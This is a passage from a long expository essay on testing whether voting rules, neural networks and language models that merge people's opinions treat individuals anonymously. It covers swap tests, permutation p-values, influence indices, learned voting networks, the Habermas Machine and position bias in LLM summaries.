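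This remedy can miss a large effect. Suppose the system picks A in 50% of runs on the original profile and in 90% on the swapped one. Two original runs disagree half the time. An original run and a swapped run also disagree half the time, because 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the swap appears to have no effect. Running the swapped profile twice reveals the effect, because two swapped runs disagree only 18% of the time. The average disagreement within a profile is then 34%, which is 16 points below the 50% disagreement between profiles. With two options, this gap always equals the square of the change in probability, here 0.4², so it is zero only if the swap doesn't change the probability.

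Suppose a tester wants a p-value and runs 500 trials of four runs each, two on the original profile and two on the swapped one. In 410 trials all four answers agree, and in 60 one answer differs from the other three. These 470 trials don't help to distinguish the profiles. In the remaining 30 trials, two runs return A and two return B. If the swap has no effect, an original run is equally likely to match any of the other three runs, so the two original runs should return one option and the two swapped runs the other in about 10 of the 30 trials. If this happens in 18, the p-value is about 0.0025.

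For more complicated outputs there is no such formula, and the tester can shuffle labels instead. Statisticians call this a permutation test, but it permutes the labels "original" and "swapped" among the four runs of each trial, not the people. It needs no further runs of the system. The tester makes m random relabellings, counts the number b that give an excess at least as large as the real one, and takes

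p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 24 of 9,999 relabellings do so, p is 25/10,000, the same 0.0025.

Many people calculate the p-value as b/m instead of (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false alarms. With 20 relabellings and a threshold of 5%, the true rate of false alarms is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. b/m can also be exactly zero, which no finite experiment can justify, because the real labelling is always one of the possible ones. *Exact Testing with Random Permutations* (2014) later gave proofs and conditions for such formulas, including that (b + 1)/(m + 1) is exact if the random relabellings are all effectively different from one another and from the real one.

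The mistake matters most when a tester checks many pairs of people. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory compares 30,000 genes with 1,000 relabellings each, and gets about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene differs. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves those zeros unchanged. Someone who checks all 4,950 pairs among 100 people faces the same problem. To keep the overall chance of any false alarm at 5%, each pair needs a p-value below about 0.00001, which takes about 99,000 relabellings per pair with the correct formula.

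The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a noisy system, because some outputs would change without any swap. The tester can instead bound the excess over that noise. Each of the 18 trials scores 1. Each of the other 12 evenly split trials scores −½, because its outputs differ less between the two profiles than between runs of the same profile. The total is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.9%. The swap could be reversing the result in 2.4% of profiles, or shifting the probability of each result by about 15 percentage points in all of them. The tester can distinguish these cases only by running individual profiles repeatedly.

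### Ties and false alarms

A well-designed system can fail a swap test when there is an exact tie. If two people disagree and the system must name one winner, it has to favour either an option or a person. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) calls this the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (always choosing a single winner).

The problem also arises with more than two people. Xia cites a theorem by Hervé Moulin that applies when people rank all the options. It says that some rule meets the three conditions unless the number of options is a divisor greater than 1 of the number of people, or a sum of such divisors. Suppose the 200 residents in the sample declaration each rank the three flood plans. The divisors of 200 greater than 1 are 2, 4, 5 and larger numbers, which can't add up to 3, so a rule that always names one plan can treat residents and plans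 alike. If one more resident joins, no such rule exists, because 201 is divisible by 3. None exists for 200 residents and two plans either, because 200 is divisible by 2.

How a system breaks ties affects the test result. A fixed order of options, such as "if tied, choose the cheaper plan", passes every swap. A coin toss makes the output vary from run to run, so a tester who ran each profile once would count about half of those ties as failures. Repeated runs prevent these false failures. A system that lets one particular person settle ties rightly fails, because that person has power nobody else has.

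Sometimes even a system that favours nobody must fail a swap test. Xia calls a profile problematic if no way of picking a single winner from the tied options can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. He proves that, in the common voting settings he studies, some tie-breaking method satisfies both on all other profiles. A fair test of a system that must always name one winner would exclude the problematic profiles and count failures on the rest. Excluding them makes little difference in large groups. If each person's opinion is a coin toss between two options, an exact tie occurs in 8% of profiles with 100 people and in 0.25% with 100,000.

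### Estimating each person's influence

A failed swap shows that the output depends on who holds which opinion, but not that anybody gains from this. A system might give extra weight to whichever record comes first, which helps a builder only if the builder's record always comes first. To tell whether a system favours a person or is only sensitive to order, the tester can estimate each person's influence, the probability that changing that person's input changes the collective output. Bhatnagar (2019), in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric*, defines influence relative to a distribution of profiles, so the tester again has to specify how the profiles arise. The tester then repeatedly draws a profile, changes only that person's opinion, and records how often the output changes.

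If everyone else's opinion is a fair coin toss, the result is the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power from the 1960s. In the committee where the chair has three votes and the four other members have one each, the chair's vote decides the outcome unless the other four all agree, so the chair's influence is 7/8. An ordinary member's vote decides the outcome only if the other three ordinary members all oppose the chair, which gives an influence of 1/8, a seventh of the chair's.

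Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) compare this index with the older Shapley–Shubik index in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*. A person's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that their switch changes the result when people switch from B to A one at a time in random order. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the chair scores 3/5 and each member 1/10. The halving search for near ties ends at a person whose switch changes the result, so a tester who repeats it with people in random orders is already estimating the Shapley–Shubik index.

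To tell whether a system favours a person or a position in the list, the tester estimates influence twice, first with the list in a fixed order and then with a new random order for each run. The table shows both estimates for 101 people and two systems, one that gives the builder eleven votes and one that gives eleven votes to whoever is first in the list.

| System | Person | Influence, fixed order with builder first | Influence, random order |
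|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven votes for the builder | Builder | 73% | 73% |
| | Anyone else | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Eleven votes for first place | Builder | 73% | 5% |
| | Anyone else | 4.4% | 5% |

The two systems are indistinguishable if the list always stays in the same order. Shuffling the list before every run fixes the second system, in the sense that everyone then has the same chance of being listed first, but it doesn't help the first system.

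Influence also measures the effect of a casting vote, which has exactly the same effect as a second vote. Among 100 people with random opinions, a person who settles every tie has an influence of 16%, and everyone else has 8%.

Measuring everyone's influence in a large group takes a lot of computation. With 100,001 people, the builder with eleven votes has an influence of 2.8% and an ordinary voter 0.25%, so a thousand runs per person would show about 28 changes for the builder and two or three for an ordinary voter. A tester would measure only the builders and a random sample of others, or the names the halving search finds.

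### Equal influence without anonymity

Equal influence does not imply anonymity. Suppose nine people vote in three districts of three, each district adopts its majority's choice, and the majority of districts decides. If the votes are

(A, A, B) (A, A, B) (B, B, B),

A wins two districts to one, although only four of the nine people want it. Now swap the first voter, who wants A, with the last, who wants B:

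(B, A, B) (A, A, B) (B, B, A).

B wins two districts to one. Sixteen of the 36 possible swaps change the result this way. On random profiles, a full reshuffle changes the result about 17% of the time, so 17 trials are usually enough to show that the rule is not anonymous.

Yet all nine voters have equal influence. A voter decides the result when the other two voters in the district disagree and the other two districts disagree. Each disagreement has a probability of 1/2, so each voter has a 1/4 probability of deciding the result.

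Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, use this kind of rule to argue that anonymity is too strict a requirement. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place and never changes a result. Exchanging the whole first district with the whole second, for example, puts the first voter in the fourth voter's place. Anonymity is stricter because it requires that no rearrangement ever change a result. They prove that equity gives everyone the same Banzhaf index. They add that many countries, including India and the United Kingdom, choose governments by roughly this kind of district rule, and that the designers acted in good faith.

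But equal influence doesn't guarantee that a system will pass a swap test, as Bhatnagar shows with a rule for eleven voters. Each voter has links to four others. If some voter and all four linked voters agree, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority wins. All eleven voters have equal influence, even if everyone leans towards one option to the same degree. But the links are so irregular that any rearrangement that moves voters changes the rule, so every swap changes the result on some profile.

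Equal influence is possible even where anonymity isn't. With an even number of voters, no rule that always picks one of two options can be both anonymous and neutral, meaning that it treats the options equally. Dhar and colleagues prove that neutral rules that always pick a winner and give every voter the same Banzhaf index exist for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. For six voters, one such rule follows the majority when there is one. When the vote splits three against three, ten of the twenty possible trios win, and each person belongs to five of them. Swapping two people's votes can change the result of a tie, so the system fails some swap tests, but it gives nobody an advantage. An AI system that has to give a definite answer to an even number of people could reasonably aim for this.

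A failed swap test can be harmful even when influence is equal, because influence is an average over random opinions and builders may know people's actual opinions. Under the district rule, four people who want A can beat five who want B if they are in the right districts. If the nine people were assigned to districts at random, A would win 21% of the time. A builder who wanted A and drew the districts after reading the opinions could make A win every time by putting two A supporters in each of two districts. A builder can't do this under majority rule, which has no districts.

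As the group grows, a smaller share of its members can be enough to decide the result. Bartholdi and colleagues show that for any number of voters n, there is an equitable rule under which some coalition of about 2√n people can decide the result by agreeing, and that fewer than √n can never do so under an equitable rule. Among 10,000 people, a group of 199 in the right places could be enough. The difference between equity and anonymity disappears if the requirement applies to groups as well as individuals. If any six voters can take the places of any other six, in any order, without changing a result, then majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule.

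## Neural networks that learn to vote: test results and built-in symmetry

Small neural networks that learn to run elections offer a clean test of anonymity because their ballots carry no names and the voting rules they copy treat every voter alike. If a network's output depends on who holds which ballot, the dependence must come from the network itself. In three experiments, Hornischer and Terzopoulou first had such networks copy known rules, then added permuted ballots to the training data, and finally trained networks directly on the axioms.

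### Accurate copies that break anonymity

The networks in the first experiment copied Plurality (the option with the most first places wins), Borda's method, and Copeland's method, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests. Elections had up to 77 voters and seven options. A network could name several winners, so it never had to break a tie by favouring a particular voter or option. Without tie-breaking, all three rules are perfectly anonymous and neutral.

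The researchers compared three types of network. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) takes all the ballots as one long row of numbers, voter by voter, and passes them through layers of simple units. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type developed for images, takes the ballots as a grid with one column per voter. A word-embedding classifier treats each ranking as a word and the whole profile as a sentence. It turns each ranking into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and chooses winners from the average. The average doesn't depend on the order of the ballots, so this network is anonymous whatever it learns.

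The profiles came from four distributions. In the simplest, every ranking is equally likely. In the Mallows distribution, rankings cluster around a reference ranking. In the urn distribution, each voter draws a ranking from an urn and returns it with extra copies, so later voters tend to repeat earlier rankings. In the Euclidean distribution, voters and options are points on a plane, and voters prefer the options nearest to them.

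Each of the 400 test profiles counted as a violation of anonymity if any of 50 random reorderings of its voters changed the winners. The MLP and the CNN copied the rules accurately but often broke anonymity, and the pattern was similar for all four distributions. The word-embedding classifier averages over voters, which preserves anonymity but not neutrality. When it copied Plurality, it named the right winners 95.4% of the time but passed the equivalent test for renamed options on only 80.5% of profiles.

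The MLP's structure helps explain its failures. In the version for 55 voters and five options, each place on the list has its own 3,200 connections to the first layer, and nothing forces these connections to match from one place to another. The training data were also uneven, because each profile had a random number of voters from 1 to 55. The first place held a ballot in every profile, and the 55th in only one profile in 55. The paper doesn't report which places ended up with the most weight, but a tester could find out by estimating each place's influence.

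### Extra examples and a penalty

An obvious remedy is to train on permuted copies of the same election, each with the same correct answer. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried this in two ways. In the first, they trained a network on ordinary profiles, then continued training it on permuted copies of those profiles and a duplicate of it on the same number of new profiles. In the second, they mixed new profiles and permuted copies in each training batch, in varying proportions.

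The permuted copies did not reliably improve anonymity or neutrality compared with an equal number of new profiles. They did reduce the need for new data, since the MLP and the word-embedding classifier were almost as accurate with 10% new profiles and 90% copies with the options renamed as with new profiles alone. One likely reason anonymity did not reliably improve is that 55 voters can be ordered in about 10⁷³ ways, so any practical number of copies covers almost none of them.

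In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the existing rules with a loss function, the quantity that training reduces, for each axiom. The anonymity loss measures how far the output moves under several random reorderings of the voters. The MLP and the CNN trained on this loss together with four others, such as a penalty for choosing an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Even so, when all profiles were equally likely, the MLP was anonymous on only 77.8% of them and the CNN on 85.2%. On the other three distributions, the MLP scored about 79% to 80% and the CNN 80% to 83%.

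Because the five losses trade off against each other, these figures don't show how anonymous a network could become if trained on anonymity alone. Anonymity would be a poor goal by itself, since a network that always chose A would be perfectly anonymous.

### How strict the score is

The MLP's score of 77.8% is the share of profiles whose winners stayed the same under all 50 reorderings, so the share of individual reorderings that changed the winners could be far below 22%. If every reordering had the same independent chance q of changing the winners, a profile would pass with probability (1 − q)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.778 gives q ≈ 0.5%. For the CNN, q is about 0.3%.

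The 0.5% estimate assumes that failures are independent, however, and they probably cluster in profiles where an option's probability is close to the 0.5 it needs to win. The real rate is therefore probably higher. If each of the 89 failed profiles had failed on just one of its 50 reorderings, the rate would be 0.4% of the 20,000 checks, and if each had failed on all 50, it would be 22%. Reporting the share of failed reorderings as well as the share of failed profiles would show the actual rate.

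Hornischer and Terzopoulou say the results can be read as surprisingly bad, because a network that copies an anonymous rule so accurately should have learned the idea of the rule, including its anonymity, or as surprisingly good, because the anonymity test requires the right answer on 50 permutations of a profile as well as on the profile itself. The arithmetic favours the second reading as an explanation of the scores. If a network is 97% accurate and its errors fall at random, it gets a profile and all 50 reorderings right only 21% of the time.

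But a voter whose ballot loses because of its place on the list has a legitimate complaint, even if this happens in one reordering out of 200. High accuracy doesn't rule out such losses, and neither did the training methods in these experiments.

### Averaging over orders

Another remedy leaves the trained network alone and changes how people use it. Instead of running the network f once, the user runs it on every order of the voters and averages the results:

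G(P) = (1/n!) Σ f(π(P)), with the sum over all permutations π.

Shuffling the voters only rearranges the terms of this sum, so G is exactly anonymous even if f is not. Computing G exactly takes one run of f for every ordering of the voters. That is two runs for two voters but 55! runs, about 10⁷³, for 55 voters, so the researchers had to use a sample of orderings.

Two schemes each used up to 120 runs per profile. The first made the output exactly neutral by using every renaming of the options (120 for five options), and always kept the voters in the same order. The second used 12 random renamings, each with ten random orders of the voters. The table shows the resulting anonymity scores on equally likely profiles.

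| Network | One run | All renamings of options | 12 renamings, ten voter orders each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 77.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| CNN | 85.2% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Word-embedding classifier | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Averaging over renamings improved anonymity even though it never reordered the voters, presumably because it evened out some of the network's errors. Adding voter orders made the CNN worse and made no measurable difference to the MLP, where the margin of error with 400 profiles is about three points either way. It also lowered neutrality from 100% to about 87% for both networks. Hornischer and Terzopoulou attribute this to interference between the two axioms when only a sample of permutations is used.

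Averaging over a sample of orders can't give exact anonymity because a profile and its shuffled version go through different sets of orders. Their averages differ slightly, which can change the winners near the 0.5 threshold. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. If the system draws new orders each time, it can also give different results for an identical list.

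Sorting takes less computation. If the system puts the ballots in alphabetical order before reading them, every shuffle of the same ballots produces the same list, so one run is enough for exact anonymity. The sort has to use a fixed criterion. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried arranging ballots for the CNN by similarity, but they started from the first voter's ranking, so the result could still depend on which voter came first. Even with a fixed criterion, a ranking that comes early in the alphabet always lands in an early place. If the network gives early places more weight, it favours certain opinions, which breaks neutrality instead.

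### Adding up the ballots

It is simpler to build a network that cannot detect order in the first place. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, argue that ordinary perceptrons waste capacity on learning such symmetries from data and risk picking up information about identity. The basic alternative, which computer scientists call DeepSets, has the form

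F(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(Σ φ(xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is one person's ballot, φ is a network that turns a ballot into a list of numbers, and ρ is a second network that turns the sum of those lists into an output. The same φ is applied to every ballot, and the sum doesn't depend on the order of the ballots, so F is anonymous for any φ and ρ.

Borda's method has this form. In Fishburn's example of seven voters, φ turns the ranking Y, X, Z into the points (1, 2, 0) for X, Y and Z. The seven lists add up to (9, 8, 4), and ρ picks the option with the largest total, which is X. If φ instead records who wins each pairwise contest on a ballot, the totals show that Y beats both X and Z by four votes to three, and a suitable ρ picks Y.

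Every anonymous rule for rankings fits the form. Three options have six possible rankings, so φ can give each ranking its own slot, with a 1 there and 0 in the other five. The total is then a tally of how many people submitted each ranking, and an anonymous rule depends only on that tally. Five options need 120 slots. The word-embedding classifier has a similar form but averages instead of adding.

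In an early demonstration, *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) compared DeepSets, a graph network and a Set Transformer with an MLP of similar size. In DeepSets, ballots affect one another only through their total. A Set Transformer lets them interact earlier through attention, which updates each ballot's numbers with a weighted mixture of the other ballots' numbers. The weights depend on the ballots' contents, not their positions, so swapping two ballots swaps their results. A final pooling step then removes the order.

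Extra interaction helped with harder rules. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. The Set Transformer identified its winner 94% of the time, compared with 89% for DeepSets and 76% for the MLP. The anonymous networks also handled larger elections. After training on elections with fewer than 100 voters, the Set Transformer still found the Borda winner 99% of the time with 150 to 199 voters. The MLP couldn't accept that many ballots because its input size is fixed.

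On other rules, accuracy barely distinguished the anonymous networks from the others. All four networks copied Plurality perfectly, and on Copeland's method the MLP scored 81%, the same as the graph network. Anil and Bao left worst-case behaviour for future work and warned against relying on such networks before someone had studied it.

### A graph of voters and candidates

DeepSets treats voters symmetrically but needs a fixed number of candidates and doesn't guarantee neutrality. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) addresses both problems by representing the election as a graph. Each voter and each candidate is a point, and the line joining a voter to a candidate carries that voter's score for that candidate. Every voter is joined to every candidate. The network repeatedly updates each point from its neighbours, using the same formula everywhere,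 and then uses each candidate's point to compute that candidate's probability of winning.

The proof of anonymity is short. Rearranging the voters rearranges only the numbers at the voters' points, which the network discards at the end, so the result stays the same. Rearranging the candidates rearranges their probabilities in the same way, a property called neutrality.

The researchers trained the network on elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates, then tested it on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It found the Borda winner every time and the Plurality winner 92% of the time, but it found the winner under the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates round by round, only 49% of the time. A provably anonymous network can therefore still reproduce the intended voting rule poorly.

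Li and colleagues also simulated strategic voters, who submit whatever ballot serves them best. About a fifth of the electorate voted through a second network trained to maximise each of these voters' benefit. Training the election network against them made it more resilient when they knew either only their own preferences or everyone's. When they knew what the result of an honest vote would be, they could still exploit it to some extent. Equal treatment of ballots therefore doesn't stop better-informed people from gaining an advantage, and the people who build these systems often have better information than anyone else.

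### What a proof adds

Testing random reorderings can't rule out a single deliberate exception, such as a line of code that makes the builder's choice win on one particular list of ballots. A proof based on the code covers every possible list of ballots, so that line would make the proof fail.

Beckert, Bormer and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Verification for Functional and Relational Properties of Voting Rules*, used software to prove that plurality voting is anonymous. They compared two methods. Bounded model checking turns a program into a logical formula and searches for any input, up to a fixed size, that breaks the required property. Deductive verification derives the property from the program step by step. Anonymity is harder to express than most properties because it concerns two runs of the program, so they proved it by coupling the two evaluations.

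For a simple count, coupling compares runs on two lists of votes. On the first list Ann votes A and Ben votes B, and on the second they have exchanged votes while everyone else's stay the same. The tallies match until the count reaches Ann. From there until it reaches Ben, the first run has one more vote for A and one fewer for B. Ben's vote removes both differences, so the final tallies are equal and the code that picks the winner receives the same numbers. The argument works for any number of voters and covers every permutation, because any permutation can be built from swaps.

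*An Introduction to Voting Rule Verification*, by Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, explicitly distinguishes proofs about a voting rule from proofs about the software that implements it. A proof about the rule may not hold for a network that adds up ballots, because computers round the results. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Adding the ballots in a different order can therefore change a total very slightly and, in an extremely close election, change the winner. Adding whole numbers, or sorting the ballots first, avoids this.

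Other properties of trained networks are much harder to prove. An and Du describe auction networks that should give bidders no reason to lie. Developers search for profitable lies during training, but a weak search can miss lies that a stronger one would find. Researchers have certified such networks only in restricted settings.

*A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* (Mehta and Hsu, 2025) presents a more general method for proving symmetry. Mehta and Hsu note that existing automated methods that exploit symmetry apply to finite models, and that it is unclear how to extend them to general programs whose data can take infinitely many values. Their system proves statements of the form "if the inputs change in this way, the outputs change in that way" for one command at a time, then combines the results. Equivariance and anonymity are both statements of this kind. Their prototype also found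 an error in a 2002 model of a physical system, where the claimed symmetry doesn't hold.

An auditor who can read the code can prove that a network of the form ρ(Σ φ(xᵢ)) is anonymous without examining what φ and ρ compute. The auditor needs to confirm that the same φ processes every record, that φ doesn't receive the record's position in the list, and that ρ receives only the sum. The proof then holds for any weights that training produces, including weights that favour a title or writing style that appears in the records.

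## Swap tests on language models that merge people's opinions

A network that adds up ballots gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model that merges written opinions is not guaranteed to. Its users usually paste the opinions one after another into a single prompt, along with any names and job titles, and the model processes the result as one long text. Language models have to be sensitive to word order, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Nothing in their design separates the order of words within an opinion, which should matter, from the order of the opinions, which shouldn't. Titles, credentials and fluent phrasing could also influence the result, because people often defer to them in the training data.

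*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ideal as permutation invariance, meaning that a model performs equally well whatever the order of the pieces of information in its prompt. This standard is too weak for summaries of people's opinions. If a model always covers the first five of twenty opinions and ignores the rest, its average coverage is 25% in every order, but which people it covers depends on the order. A tester therefore needs a score for each person as well as an average.

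### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The Habermas Machine helps a small group, usually of five, to write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

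1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given that person's opinion.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
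5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each person writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group votes again.

The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats all the others wins, and if no candidate does, the method compares chains of pairwise wins. Near-copies of a candidate don't split its vote, which matters when one model has written all 16 candidates.

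To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

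Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, also rose by about eight percentage points. It didn't rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

### Which steps are anonymous

The voting in steps 4 and 5 is anonymous because the result of the Schulze method depends only on how many people submit each ranking. Tessler and colleagues call the simulated election fair because every participant's vote has equal weight.

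Step 3 is anonymous in the sense that the order of the participants doesn't matter. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the reward model receives one person's opinion and one candidate statement at a time, so it can't detect who came first. Its predictions can still depend on how people write. Suppose it predicts Alice's ranking correctly but can't interpret Bob's clumsy prose, so it ranks the candidates for him almost at random. Bob's vote then counts as much as Alice's but barely reflects his views. Step 5 partly corrects this, because Bob ranks the winners himself.

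Step 2 has no built-in symmetry, because one model processes all the opinions in sequence. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which covers an earlier version of the system, describes a partial remedy. The researchers shuffled the opinions for each of the 16 candidates, and again for each pass through the training data, to make the model less sensitive to their order.

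Randomly ordering people's opinions spreads the advantage of position across the group but doesn't remove it. A given person has a 97% chance of coming first in at least one of the 16 prompts in a group of five, but only a 56% chance in a group of 20. If the model favours whoever comes first, nearly half of the larger group would have no candidate that leans their way.

An anonymous vote can't fix this, because it can only choose among the candidates it is given. If all 16 propose raising the retirement age slowly, the vote picks the most popular version, and nobody can vote to leave the age unchanged. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) argues that prompting a model to write a consensus statement can give the model a new form of agenda control. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has the same weakness, since it prompts a model with information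 about every member of a group to produce one clear stance.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine gave minority opinions too little weight. They used a model that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the statement. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

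This is good evidence that dissenters aren't ignored, but it can't show that the machine treats individuals alike. Suppose the first person on the list counts double, and one person in a group of five dissents. The dissenter is listed first one time in five, with a weight of 2/6, and otherwise has a weight of 1/6. The dissenter's average weight is therefore exactly 1/5, a fair share.

### What happens when the order changes

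The cleanest reordering experiment provides only indirect evidence, because it used news articles instead of people's opinions. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) compiled 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six orders after being told to represent all sides fairly. Ma then compared each summary with its sources using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

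In Ma's study, summaries were closer to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 in BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for the second and third articles didn't differ. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, and two other measures, of shared wording and factual support, showed no significant effect. Ma ran each order only once, so the study has no separate noise baseline, although noise alone would not favour the first article. The effect is probably real for this model, but it's small, and a higher BERTScore doesn't mean the summary took the first article's side.

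Evidence on actual opinions is less consistent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. Its introduction lists order bias among the findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it as evidence that models are sensitive to input order. But the 2025 paper's analysis of order, which covers two models, found no meaningful effect.

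The differences are much larger in summaries of parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's speech from the summary alone, and the researchers scored the reconstruction against the original. A speaker gets a low score if the summary omits them or attributes their position to someone else. The table shows the scores implied by the researchers' regression for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate.

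| Model | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change this pattern. Summarising each speech separately, then merging the summaries by theme, worked better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38 and the middle speaker's rose from 0.17 to 0.26.

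The speakers kept their real places, however, so this was not an order swap, and part of the difference may come from who speaks when, for example if party leaders open debates with clearer speeches. The researchers also made only one summary from the English transcript and one from the multilingual original for each combination of debate, model and method, with no repeat runs to measure noise. But summaries from different models favoured different ends of the debate, and the pattern changed with the method of summarising. Neither would happen if the speeches alone explained the difference.

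Being first can also be a disadvantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three language-model agents with different preferences planned a group trip. The researchers ran each of 50 meetings three times at each level of conflict, rotating the agents through the speaking positions. When preferences conflicted, the group accepted the first speaker's proposals significantly less often, perhaps because later speakers could adapt to what they had heard. A tester should therefore check for any difference between positions rather than assume that the first does best.

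### Names, status and writing style

No published test appears to have swapped the names of a developer's own staff with other people's. A model could plausibly favor its developer's staff, since xAI's chatbot Grok has looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

The closest published design, in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), tests whether models tell a single user what they want to hear. Its prompts contain a label for the user's identity, a first-person opinion, both or neither, so the researchers can measure the effects of identity and opinion separately. They had GPT-4.1 write 900 opinions without religious, occupational, age or geographic cues, then scanned the texts for any that remained. Swapping names within a group requires the same care, because an opinion that begins "In my years running this laboratory" still identifies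 its writer after the names are swapped.

Some systems remove names. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from council meetings, ten at a time, after software has deleted speakers' names and home addresses. Swapping names should therefore not affect the summaries. But self-descriptions can remain, as with Dennis the lighthouse keeper, and the tool also has to select which ten comments to include, though the research team chose them for four suggested issues.

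Writing style is harder to remove. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two Claude models represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when the models worked from official English translations. They suggest that the translations lost information. If so, the unfairness began before the models received the text.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* may show an effect of style within one language. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. Summaries were less representative of people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so these gaps are far larger than chance would explain.

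A summary can under-represent a minority view without violating anonymity, as long as it would do so no matter who held the view. But the researchers point out that self-described minorities often wrote hesitantly, using phrases like "I'm not sure", and suggest that this made them easier to overlook. If so, a confident writer with the same view would have been covered better, and a value swap would reveal the difference.

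*DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that language models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments that people submitted. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, against 16% of people's, and 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience, against 5.8% of people's. The models agreed most with government and industry, which write in the same style as the models. This is a good reason to test whether a model favours such writing when summarising, though it doesn't show that one would.

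### A protocol for 20 opinions

The following test applies to any system that turns a list of opinions into one statement. A tester could use data published by the Habermas Machine's developers, including opinions from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that every group discussed the same nine questions, one of which was whether to reduce the number of people in prison.

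For each question, the tester draws ten opinions in favour and ten against, all of similar length, and gives each an invented name and an ordinary job. An even split makes a small extra weight easier to detect. The tester then picks one opinion from each side, and one of the two will carry the builder's name. The runs for each question are:

| Test | What changes | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | The list rotates until every record has been in each of the 20 places, with two runs per order | 40 |
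| Name swap | The builder's real name and title go on the opinion in favour for ten runs, then trade places with the other person's name and title for ten | 20 |
| Name swap with an outsider | The same, with the head of a hospital instead of the builder | 20 |
| Value swap | The builder is in favour and the other person against for ten runs, then the reverse for ten | 20 |

That makes 100 summaries per question and 900 in all. For the name and value swaps, the tester shuffles the list before each run and uses the same ten shuffles before and after the swap, so order effects cancel out. The hospital head lets the tester distinguish deference to status in general from favouritism towards the builder's company.

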